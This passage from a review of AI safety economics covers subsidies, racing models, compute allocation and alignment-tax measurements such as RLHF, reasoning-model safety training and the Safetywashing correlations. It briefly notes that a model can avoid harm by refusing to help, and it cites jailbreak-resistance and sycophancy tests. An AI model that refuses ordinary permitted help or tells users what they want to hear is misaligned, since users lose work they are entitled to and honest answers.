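- a subsidy that developers can spend only on safety research
- a subsidy on all of a developer's spending, available only if an auditor certifies that its plans meet a safety threshold
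- a penalty for developers that fail such an audit

Roughly speaking, all three promote safety better than the plain subsidy. The certified subsidy and the penalty can achieve much more safety than the safety-only subsidy and cost much less.

A likely reason is that a certificate limits how much developers can compensate. In the earlier illustration, developers responded to cheap safety compute by raising performance. A developer that needs a certificate can do this only if it buys enough extra safety to stay above the threshold. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1.5, raising performance by 10% would require 33% more safety compute to keep the odds unchanged.

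The certificate depends on how safe the developer will be *after* it receives the subsidy. This avoids the risk of picking a developer that looks careful but might become less careful once it has the money. It also gives rivals a reason to qualify, whereas a subsidy reserved for one developer might provoke them to take more risks.

Developers may even welcome penalties. If they would all prefer a safer race but each would gain by cutting back on safety, a penalty for doing so can make the safe outcome stable. They might prefer a severe penalty if a mild one would not deter their competitors. This assumes that an auditor can judge in advance how safe a system will be.

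Taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can also differ in their side effects. Han and colleagues (2021) compared them in an evolutionary model, in which firms copy strategies that have worked for others. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, both policies reduce risk under certain conditions, but only taxes can suppress more innovation than is desirable. Jensen and colleagues object that the model leaves out international competition. A country may regulate too little because it wants its own developers to win.

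### Safety breakthroughs that developers spend on performance

Safety research can also reach developers as a finished result they can all use. Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe model this case in a 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*. The research group Modeling Cooperation turned the model into an interactive web tool and describes how it works.

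At any given time, developers face a tradeoff between safety and performance, and a curve shows the best safety they can achieve at each level of performance. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so developers could build safer systems with the same performance or more powerful systems with the same safety. Because each wants to beat its rivals, they move along the new curve towards higher performance, which can cancel the whole safety gain.

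Once developers reach a performance limit, beyond which further improvement is prohibitively expensive, they can no longer respond to the breakthrough by increasing performance, so it lowers risk. The limit has the same effect as the ceiling on capability in Trammell's single-lab model.

Jensen and colleagues' equations illustrate the difference. Suppose a breakthrough doubles A, and with it the odds of safety at any given performance. If θ is 1.5, developers can increase performance by 59% before the odds fall back to their original level. If a limit stops them after a 20% increase, the odds end up 52% higher than before the breakthrough. A developer that began with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster would then have a 93% chance.

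Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may be most useful when developers care little about safety, because reckless developers have already pushed performance to the limit. Somewhat careful developers can still increase performance, so a small safety improvement may lead them to take more risk, and only the largest improvements are sure to help.

A breakthrough can also raise total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions. The safety improvement has to work at every level of performance, and who wins the race has to depend on performance in a particular way. Modeling Cooperation considers this outcome highly unlikely in practice. For research with capability spillovers, the more relevant caveat is that the limit may move. If a safety technique also lets developers reach higher performance, it moves the limit outwards, and developers at the limit will take some of the benefit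 as performance. Modeling Cooperation expects them to compensate less than developers far from the limit would.

### Faster safety progress and the decision to race

Developers can also change their speed in response to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continually choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

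A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. When firms race, both advance at full speed forever. When they pace, a firm that is behind catches up while the leader may wait for it, and if the two are level at the threshold, they advance only as fast as safety does.

Pacing and racing can each be an equilibrium, depending on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. In the simplest case, the rate of disaster is constant. Let a be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and b the rate at which they fall with its rival's. Pacing is an equilibrium if the rate of disaster is at least (1 − g)(a − b), and racing is an equilibrium if it is at most (1 − g)a. Suppose a is 2, b is 1, and the rate of disaster is 0.3 per unit of time.

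| Speed of safety progress g | Pacing requires a disaster rate of at least | Racing requires a disaster rate of at most | Equilibrium at a rate of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | racing only |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | both |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | pacing only |

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms that stay with the threshold can grow more quickly, so they give up less by not racing. A subsidy that sped up safety research could therefore make firms more careful, which is the opposite of risk compensation.

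Faster safety progress can make cooperation possible without causing it. In the middle row, both firms would rather pace, but if each expects the other to race, neither gains by slowing down alone.

Racing is also harder to eliminate if danger rises gradually with distance above the threshold. When safety progress is almost as fast as full-speed development, racing firms move above the threshold slowly, so danger takes a long time to build up. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can then remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1, provided danger rises gradually enough with distance. Faster safety progress still lowers the chance of disaster by any given date, even though the firms keep racing.

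Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a system, the firm can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing then lasts only if that delay is short. A safety subsidy may therefore achieve more if recipients must also reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator.

In this model, safety progress comes from outside the firms and does not increase their capability. When the rate of disaster is constant, firms' willingness to pace depends on the gap between full speed and the speed of safety progress. If spillovers meant that the same research raised both speeds by 0.1, the gap would stay the same and firms would be no more willing to pace. A subsidy's success should therefore be measured by how much more it speeds up safety than capability, rather than by safety progress alone.

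### The size of the effect in a calibrated race

Gan models a race among three labs numerically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The race covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, each lab spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety and the rest on serving customers. The period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

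These inputs are judgments about a scenario, and most of the main ones come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan presents the results as an illustration, not an estimate of actual risk.

Gan raises the share of compute that every lab must spend on safety and calculates how the labs respond. Gan compares the result with a rule that sets the same speed for all labs, chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

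| Safety share of compute | Capability research share when labs race | Catastrophe risk when labs race | Catastrophe risk under a common speed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

Imposing a 25% safety share on every lab thus cuts the risk from 75% to 54%. A common speed rule cuts it far more, even with the original 5% share. The 25% share achieves less partly because labs respond to the extra safety by racing faster. They put all their remaining compute into capability research and leave none for customers. If they had kept capability research at 50%, the risk would have fallen below 51%.

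The benefit is modest partly because Gan's model assumes that half of the baseline learning about safety needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns to compute. Five times as much safety compute therefore increases the rate of learning by only 62%. If safety research responded better to compute, the same requirement would reduce risk by more.

Grants that make safety research more productive have a similar effect. When each month of research yields 25% more safety knowledge, the risk falls to 63% if labs keep the same speed, and to 66% once they race faster. If research becomes twice as productive, the risk falls to 44%. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing, a form of risk compensation, cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. The model omits capability spillovers from safety research, which would reduce the gain further.

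The labs keep racing because safety work does not remove the reward for being ahead. In the baseline, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. If the labs acted together, they would accept it for a cut of 0.25 points. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points, and most of the rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. A safety subsidy changes how much danger a month of delay removes, but it does not change the reduction a lab requires before it will wait.

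Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. They agreed to safety controls and outside audits, but the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, such audits can lower risk by increasing safety effort or making it more productive, but they don't change how much each lab gains from speeding up.

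## Models of dividing research between safety and capability

A planner who could direct all research could decide how much should make AI safer and how much should make it more capable, without worrying about competition between developers. The planner could then look for subsidies and taxes that lead researchers to the same division. Climate economists have studied the similar problem of moving research from polluting technologies to clean ones.

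### Clean and dirty technologies

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that uses a clean input and a dirty one, such as renewable energy and fossil fuel. Producing the dirty input damages the environment, and enough damage causes an irreversible disaster. In each period, scientists work on whichever technology is more profitable to improve, so a government can redirect them by changing the profits.

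Each improvement builds on earlier ones, so research on the more advanced technology is more rewarding. If the two inputs can easily replace each other, the more advanced technology also has the larger market. The dirty technology starts ahead, so without intervention scientists work only on it, its lead grows, and the economy ends in disaster.

A subsidy for clean research can reverse this. While it lasts, the clean technology catches up, and once it is far enough ahead, scientists keep improving it without a subsidy. But the economy may go on using more and more of the dirty input. That depends on the elasticity of substitution ε, which measures how readily buyers switch between the inputs when relative prices change. If the productivity of clean technology grows by a factor of 1 + g per period, production of the dirty input eventually changes by a factor of

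(1 + g)<sup>1 − ε(1 − α)</sup>

where 1 − α is the share of each input's value that goes to workers. Suppose this share is two thirds and g is 2%. If ε is 3, dirty production shrinks by about 2% per period. If ε is 1.2, it grows by 0.4% per period even though nobody is improving dirty technology any more, because clean progress makes the whole economy more productive, including the part that builds machines for the dirty sector.

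A temporary subsidy is therefore enough to prevent disaster only if ε is at least 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 in this example, and the environment starts in good enough condition. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, preventing disaster requires permanent intervention. If ε is below 1, the inputs are complements, and preventing disaster requires stopping long-run growth.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best policy combines the research subsidy with a tax on the dirty input. The tax reduces pollution now, while the subsidy improves the technologies available later. A tax alone could do both, but it would usually have to be higher and would cut current output more than necessary. Delay also does harm, because the dirty technology's lead keeps growing.

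### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI research also builds on earlier research, and private labs also follow profits, so early support for a neglected line of work could have lasting effects. The case for using two policies applies to AI too. A subsidy for safety research does not limit the use of dangerous systems already in use, but a tax or licence requirement can. Such measures can also limit risk compensation when safety research makes deployment more attractive.

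The comparison is weaker on substitution, because renewable energy replaces fossil fuel, while most safety research improves the same systems that create the danger. RLHF, for example, is more like a filter on a coal plant's chimney than a wind farm. Another version of Acemoglu and colleagues' model fits this case better. It has only one kind of machine, which researchers can make either more productive or less polluting. Subsidies for reducing pollution can still prevent disaster, but they slow growth by drawing researchers away from productivity, and they have to be permanent because cleaner machines never drive dirty ones out of the market.

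A safety subsidy of this kind would be a permanent expense. A temporary subsidy might be enough for a safe AI design that could eventually outcompete riskier designs, or for a method with a negative alignment tax.

The effect of spillovers also differs between clean technology and AI safety. Acemoglu and colleagues note that their main results hold with some spillover between clean and dirty research, provided that clean technology can eventually advance on its own. When clean and dirty inputs are strong substitutes, spillovers do little harm because the economy is moving away from the dirty input anyway. An AI developer, by contrast, uses the capability it gains from safety research in the same systems the research was meant to make safer. A government can also tax fuel by the tonne, but it has no comparable measure of how dangerous an AI system is.

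### When nobody knows which technology is harmful

The climate model assumes that the planner knows which technology is dirty. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), by the economist Joshua Gans, drops this assumption. It considers two designs for a general-purpose technology such as AI, each of which suits some industries better than others. Either design may prove harmful, and people can find out only by using it.

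Gans shows that when a design proves harmful, a planner may want to "double down" on researching it rather than move research elsewhere. Suppose each successful round of research adds 1 to a design's benefits, and a harmful design does damage of 1.5. The design isn't worth using after one success, but it is after two, when its benefits of 2 exceed the damage. If the alternative is still undeveloped and might be harmful too, improving the first design can be the better choice.

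In this example, the planner should put more than half of the scientists on the harmful design if the alternative has more than a one-in-three chance of also being harmful. If that chance is 40%, a success on the harmful design is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, while a success on the alternative is worth 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.4. If the chance is 20%, a success on the alternative is worth 0.7, so the alternative should get more of the scientists.

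This result assumes that research increases a design's benefits but not its harm. That assumption may suit AI products that do limited, predictable damage. It is much less convincing for systems that become more dangerous as they become more capable, because the second success would also increase the damage. Learning through use is also a poor way to find out about a catastrophe that nobody could recover from.

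Gans finds that making developers pay for harm after it occurs often works better than restricting research or use in advance. Liability makes them consider known and possible harms, without requiring a regulator to choose a design early. But it does little about catastrophes that a developer could not pay for.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, sets aside the choice between technologies and asks how much of its income a society should spend on making AI less likely to kill everyone. In his model, people give up some consumption for about ten years and in return face a lower risk at the end of that time. They should keep increasing spending until the last dollar is worth as much to them in added safety as in consumption. This gives

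s/(1 − s) = η · δ · V

where s is the share of gross domestic product (GDP) to spend each year, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the remaining risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of average consumption. With a risk of 1% and a cautious η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so spending should be about 1.8% of GDP.

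Jones then calculates the best amount to spend when the effectiveness of spending depends on how much society already spends. In his baseline, the risk is 1% without any spending, and no amount of money could remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The table shows how the best amount changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best annual spending (share of GDP) |
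|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% without spending | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% without spending | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| People also value a future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

He also runs 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP, and it is at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. In a third of all the simulations, the best amount is zero, because the risk is very low or spending does too little to reduce it.

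In this model, safety spending always lowers the risk and income is fixed in advance, so safety research cannot raise capability, speed up AI, or make it more profitable. Jones's figures therefore apply to spending with negligible side effects.

Suppose, as an illustration, that capability spillovers cancel 60% of the risk reduction the money buys. In his equations, the best level of spending then falls from 15.8% to 5.9% of GDP, the same as if only a fifth of the risk were removable. If spillovers cancel more than about three quarters of the reduction, the best amount is zero. The money would still reduce risk, but by too little to be worth the lost consumption.

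Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, and spend the revenue on safety research. This would resemble the climate policy of combining a tax with a subsidy, although a tax on all chips would also make safety research more expensive.

### Three uses for a lab's compute

Even with more money, labs may not be able to buy much extra compute at short notice. Anthropic, for example, reports that it obtains most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well in advance. If the supply is fixed, more compute for safety means less for something else. Gan asks in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* where the extra compute for safety should come from.

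The scenario is close to the one in Gan's race model. It has the same 18-month period, 75% probability of catastrophe and normal division of compute (50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers). But there is only one lab, and a regulator decides how the lab divides its compute.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that makes every later system less dangerous. The danger in any month is

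(danger from running the current system + danger from advancing to a stronger one) · e<sup>−S</sup>

Each month that a system is in use adds danger. The danger from advancing capabilities depends on how far they rise, not on how long that takes. Slower progress therefore prolongs exposure to each system, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to grow before stronger systems arrive.

Each month, S grows by

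0.086 · (½ + ½ · √(s/5%))

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety. As in the race model, half of the learning at the normal 5% share needs no dedicated compute. It can come from studying deployed systems, for instance. With a 5% share, the knowledge gained over 18 months cuts the danger at the end to about 21% of what it would otherwise be. With a 14.8% share, it cuts it to about 12%.

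The figure of 0.086 comes from a judgment that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces danger.

### Who should give up compute

The regulator minimises the probability of catastrophe within two limits. In the main case, customers can lose services worth at most 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months, and no capability milestone can arrive more than 12 months late.

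Taking the extra safety compute from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. In the baseline, the benefit of the extra time for learning outweighs the harm of longer exposure to each system, so a percentage point of compute taken from capability research removes 25% more danger than one taken from customers.

Slowing capability research also harms customers, who wait longer for better systems and for the chips that the lab frees when it finishes its research. If customers could use all of those chips as soon as they were freed, their share of compute would rise from 45% to 95%, and delaying that increase would be so harmful that it is better to take the safety compute from customers at the start. If they could use none of the freed chips, their share would stay at 45%, and it would be better to take the safety compute from capability research.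 The two options are equally good when the customers' share rises to 63.5%.

The answer also changes when customers have already given up a lot, because each further cut hurts them more. Once the limit on lost services exceeds about 30%, capability research should contribute compute even if customers could use all the freed chips. At the 11.5% limit, it should also contribute if it starts with more than 64% of the lab's compute. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. This points towards taking compute from research, although the figure also includes spending on free users and internal use.

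The model contains no prices, so it doesn't determine who should pay. A subsidy could compensate a lab for serving fewer customers or for slowing its capability research. An ordinary safety grant lets the lab choose which to cut. In Gan's race model, labs that had to do more safety work took the compute for it from customers and also increased their capability research.

### Spending on safety early

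Timing makes a large difference, even when all the extra compute comes from customers. The table compares rules that each reduce customers' services by 11.5%.

| Rule | Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Normal division | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | over a third at first, falling to 5% by the halfway point in capability | 51% |

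Early safety research protects against nearly all of the danger still to come. It also takes little away from customers, because the lab starts with less compute and weaker systems, so each percentage point of compute provides fewer services. Letting the twelve-stage rule also cut capability research lowers the probability by less than one further point.

The risk levels depend heavily on the assumed productivity of safety research. If a 12-month pause would reduce the probability of catastrophe only to 50%, the best twelve-stage rule leaves it at 58%. If the pause would reduce it to 30%, the rule leaves it at 43%. If the initial probability is 25% instead of 75%, the rule reduces it to 14%.

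*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a more extreme form of early safety spending, in which a lab first puts all of its compute into safety research and then follows its original development path. Compute doubles every six months, so a lab that starts a year late can follow that path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It can use much of the rest for safety.

Gan considers a version of this plan that must keep monthly danger below a ceiling and meet the 12-month deadline. When safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to meet both limits, the probability of catastrophe is 8%. The plan then reduces customer services by 13% over five years, compared with about 0.4% for the rules in the table.

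### Why spillovers help a regulator but can hurt in a race

A regulator may have to choose a rule before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tests this situation with 13 versions of the technology. In some versions, safety research is either more productive or less productive, and in others its results carry over less well to stronger systems. In three versions, safety research also advances capability, and five units of safety compute contribute as much to capability as one unit of capability compute.

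The regulator must choose one constant division of compute that stays within the limits in every version. Gan compares the resulting risk with the risk the regulator could have achieved if it had known the version in advance. In the ten versions without spillovers, the difference is at most 0.28 percentage points, whatever the limit on lost services. With spillovers, it reaches 5.9 points at the main 11.5% limit. The table shows four of the versions, assuming that customers can use all the freed chips.

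| Version of the technology | Risk under the fixed rule | Risk if the regulator knew the version |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Safety research half as productive | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Safety compute also advances capability | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| As above, and safety learning speeds up as total compute grows | 36.2% | 30.3% |

The difference in the second row is small because knowing in advance that safety research is weak wouldn't have led to a better division of compute. The probability of catastrophe under the fixed rule is still very high.

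In the third row, the spillover adds only 0.6 points to the risk under the fixed rule. Most of the 5.4-point difference comes from additional safety research that the fixed rule does not fund. Under that rule, the spillover speeds up capability research by about 2%, which ends the period roughly six days earlier, so customers get better systems and the freed chips sooner. Using Gan's figures for the cost of delay, this gain is worth about a third of the services that customers were allowed to lose. A regulator who knew about the spillover could use the saving to fund more safety research.

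In the earlier race illustration, by contrast, a large enough spillover made a safety subsidy harmful. In Gan's model, the lab stops at the same level of capability with or without the spillover, so the spillover only changes when it gets there. In the race, performance has no fixed endpoint, and the spillover leaves both developers with more powerful systems that are harder to keep safe. Gan's regulator can also take compute away from capability research if progress becomes too fast, whereas a racing developer that did this would fall behind.

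So the same spillover can save money under an enforced limit on capability but add danger without one. Gan's result also depends on the danger ending when the lab reaches the final level. If the lab could go on to build even more dangerous systems, reaching that level sooner would be less of an advantage.

In Gan's model, the regulator benefits more from learning whether spillovers exist than from learning whether safety research is weak. When customers can use all the freed chips, knowing about spillovers reduces the largest difference from 5.9 points to zero, while knowing about weak productivity doesn't reduce it. Gan assumes the one-to-five ratio behind these results rather than measuring it from actual safety research.

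## Measurements of how safety methods change what models can do

The models described so far rely on assumptions about how much safety research adds to capability, and experiments on AI systems offer some evidence about this. Some researchers apply a safety method to an AI model and compare its test scores before and after. Others take dozens of finished AI models and check whether those that do well on safety tests also do well on capability tests. Before-and-after experiments give better evidence of what a method does, but comparisons across models cover many more kinds of safety research.

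### What RLHF did to GPT-3

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3, its language model whose largest version has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

Raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

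Some of InstructGPT's improvement was in safety. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When instructed to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. But it was no less biased, and when instructed to produce toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues had prioritized helpfulness in the training data, so the model got better at following all kinds of instructions, including harmful ones.

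The same training lowered scores on several standard tests. OpenAI recovered part of the loss by mixing RLHF with more training on the kind of text GPT-3 originally learned from. The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest models, tested with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF mixed with original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
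| Counting and comparing facts in a passage (DROP) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

With a few worked examples in the prompt, the mixed version matched GPT-3 on SQuAD and came within about two points on DROP.

The alignment tax was therefore negative when measured by raters' preferences but mostly positive on these tests. A company that sells a chatbot has reason to care more about the preferences. RLHF also took little compute, with the final training runs for the largest InstructGPT using less than 2% of the amount used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was better value than training larger ones, and a developer that agrees does not need a subsidy to use RLHF.

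### How the alignment tax changes with model size

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that modest alignment measures did not harm the performance of large models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then tested RLHF on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They trained the models to be both helpful and harmless, and averaged the models' scores on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language.

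RLHF lowered the average score of small models. For models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, it raised the average score when the prompt contained no worked examples and left it about the same when the prompt contained some. Bai and colleagues call the improvement an "alignment bonus". They note that the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which may be one reason it suited large models better.

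The pattern was similar for programming. The feedback included hardly any code, yet RLHF improved the coding scores of large models that had already trained on Python. The gain was modest, and a well-written prompt did slightly better than RLHF. This suggests that RLHF mainly made existing abilities easier to use rather than adding new ones.

It is harder to say how much the safety part of the training contributed. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, since a model can avoid harm by refusing to help. Reward models trained on only one kind of judgment predicted the other worse than chance. The conflict was milder in large models. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, the smallest reward model's accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4%, while the largest model's fell by 1.5%. But the main comparison of test scores covers models trained for both goals at once,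 so it doesn't show whether harmlessness training alone would have raised scores.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work after 2022 in which RLHF still reduced models' abilities in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Merging models was the most effective remedy, but a slight loss remained.

### Safety training and reasoning models

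The largest recent losses in capability are in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. The answers were short, fixed refusals in one version of the data and included long passages of reasoning in the other.

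Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, also trained a model on short refusals, using the smaller s1.1-7B. They suspected that models lose reasoning ability when trained to imitate text unlike their own. To test this, they had the model reword the training answers before learning from them.

| Model | Safety training | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
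|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B | Short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B | Long reasoned answers | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-7B | None | 57.8% | 55.1% |
| s1.1-7B | Short refusals | 18.5% | 1.2% |
| s1.1-7B | Short refusals, reworded by the model | 48.7% | 1.9% |

The last column is the share of 1,000 harmful test questions to which a model gave a harmful answer. The two models' reasoning scores come from different sets of tests, so they cannot be compared with each other.

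Short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but they halved the larger model's reasoning score and cut the smaller one's by two thirds. That left s1.1-7B far below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, which scored 40.2%. Rewording recovered 30 of the 39 points that s1.1-7B had lost. With two other sets of safety data, it recovered 21 points and 3 points. Xie and colleagues also found that as few as ten examples could make the model refuse harmful requests, which suggests that it could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

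In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) limited how much safety training could change a model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and learns only a simple correction to them. LoRA made models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters about as safe as full training did, and their scores in maths, science and coding stayed close to those of the original models. The 7-billion-parameter model improved, while the 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at coding. The method was not effective on a model trained to follow instructions rather than to reason. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

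Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, report that they removed the loss entirely on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. They define the safety tax as

T = max(0, R<sub>before</sub> − R<sub>after</sub>)

where R is the model's average score on reasoning tasks before and after safety training. This definition records losses but not gains, so the tax can never be negative.

At each training step, their method works out a change s to the parameters that would make the model safer and a change r that would make it reason better. If the two conflict, it removes the part of s that works against r:

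s′ = s − (s · r / |r|<sup>2</sup>) · r

where s · r is negative when the changes conflict. If r is (1, 0) and s is (−0.6, 0.8), for example, the new safety change is (0, 0.8). It keeps 80% of its original size and, as long as the step is small, does not reduce reasoning. The method also trains the model on maths and coding problems at the same time. Some of the reasoning it preserves may therefore come from extra capability training, and a subsidy for using it would help to pay for that training.

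A method that reduces the tax may have a capability spillover, depending on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have released the weakened model, recovering 30 points of reasoning makes the product more capable. If the developer would have skipped the safety training, the new method makes the product safer and slightly less capable.

Huang and colleagues also provide evidence on how capability affects safety. Reasoning training had raised the average score of the model behind s1.1-32B from 40.8% to 63.4%, but also its share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. Among the three reasoning models they tested, those with higher scores gave more harmful answers. In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, this would point to a positive θ, meaning that more capable systems are harder to make safe. But harmful answers to test questions are a poor proxy for the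 chance of a disaster, and three models are a very small sample.

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues had warned that results from small models could be misleading, because alignment training had made their small models less capable but their large ones more capable.

### Reward modelling and interpretability

There is some direct evidence that better reward models make AI more useful. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward model roughly every week, adding comparisons of their assistant's latest answers as it improved. To check that this did more than add data, they trained two 52-billion-parameter models for helpfulness on equal numbers of comparisons, the first using mostly comparisons from early models and the second including many from later, better ones. Raters clearly preferred the second model.

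For other work, the evidence is mostly researchers' own expectations. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls capability gains from safety work "capabilities externalities" and asks researchers to report them alongside safety gains. Some papers now discuss the balance in an appendix. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), which studies reward modelling, acknowledges that further improvements could make advanced systems more capable and bring existential risk closer, but it does not measure the effect.

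There is even less evidence about how interpretability affects capabilities. The earlier anecdote about longer inputs doesn't include an estimate of how much interpretability contributed. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which studies models' internal workings, mentions that people may worry less about deceptive AI and so race harder, but this would be risk compensation, not a capability spillover.

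### The Safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared many models' scores on safety and capability tests. The paper defines "safetywashing" as presenting capability improvements as safety progress. If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, a developer can claim safety progress just by training a larger model.

They first gave each model a single capability score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. A statistical method called principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the 12 results that best separates the models:

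capability score = w<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>12</sub>z<sub>12</sub>

where each z is a model's rescaled result on one test and each w is that test's weight. This one number captures 71% of the variation in the results. Llama-3 70B scores 4.58, for instance, and the older and smaller Llama-2 7B scores −1.86.

For each safety test, Ren and colleagues ranked the models from least to most safe and compared this ranking with the models' ranking by capability score. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 100% if they are identical, 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Capability tests have an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low.

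| What the safety test covers | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions used in research on overseeing advanced AI | QuALITY | 89% |
| Knowledge of moral norms | ETHICS | 82% |
| Language questions chosen to fool older models | ANLI | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Giving answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
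| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Knowing how likely an answer is to be right | RMS calibration error | 20% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −28% to −43% |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −81% to −88% |

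Scores on about half of the safety tests in the study follow capability closely. Ren and colleagues found similar results when they used estimated training compute, which was available for most of the 26 models. A negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse. This is unsurprising for WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge and gives a higher safety score to models that know less.

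Tests with similar purposes can differ widely in how they correlate with capability. The Brier score, another common measure of calibration, has a 96% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards right answers. One version of BBQ, a test of social bias, has a −37% correlation with capability. Another version, in which the text supplies the answer, has a 77% correlation, yet developers have reported it as a safety measure. Ren and colleagues want the correlation with capability reported for every new safety test, because intuition is a poor guide.

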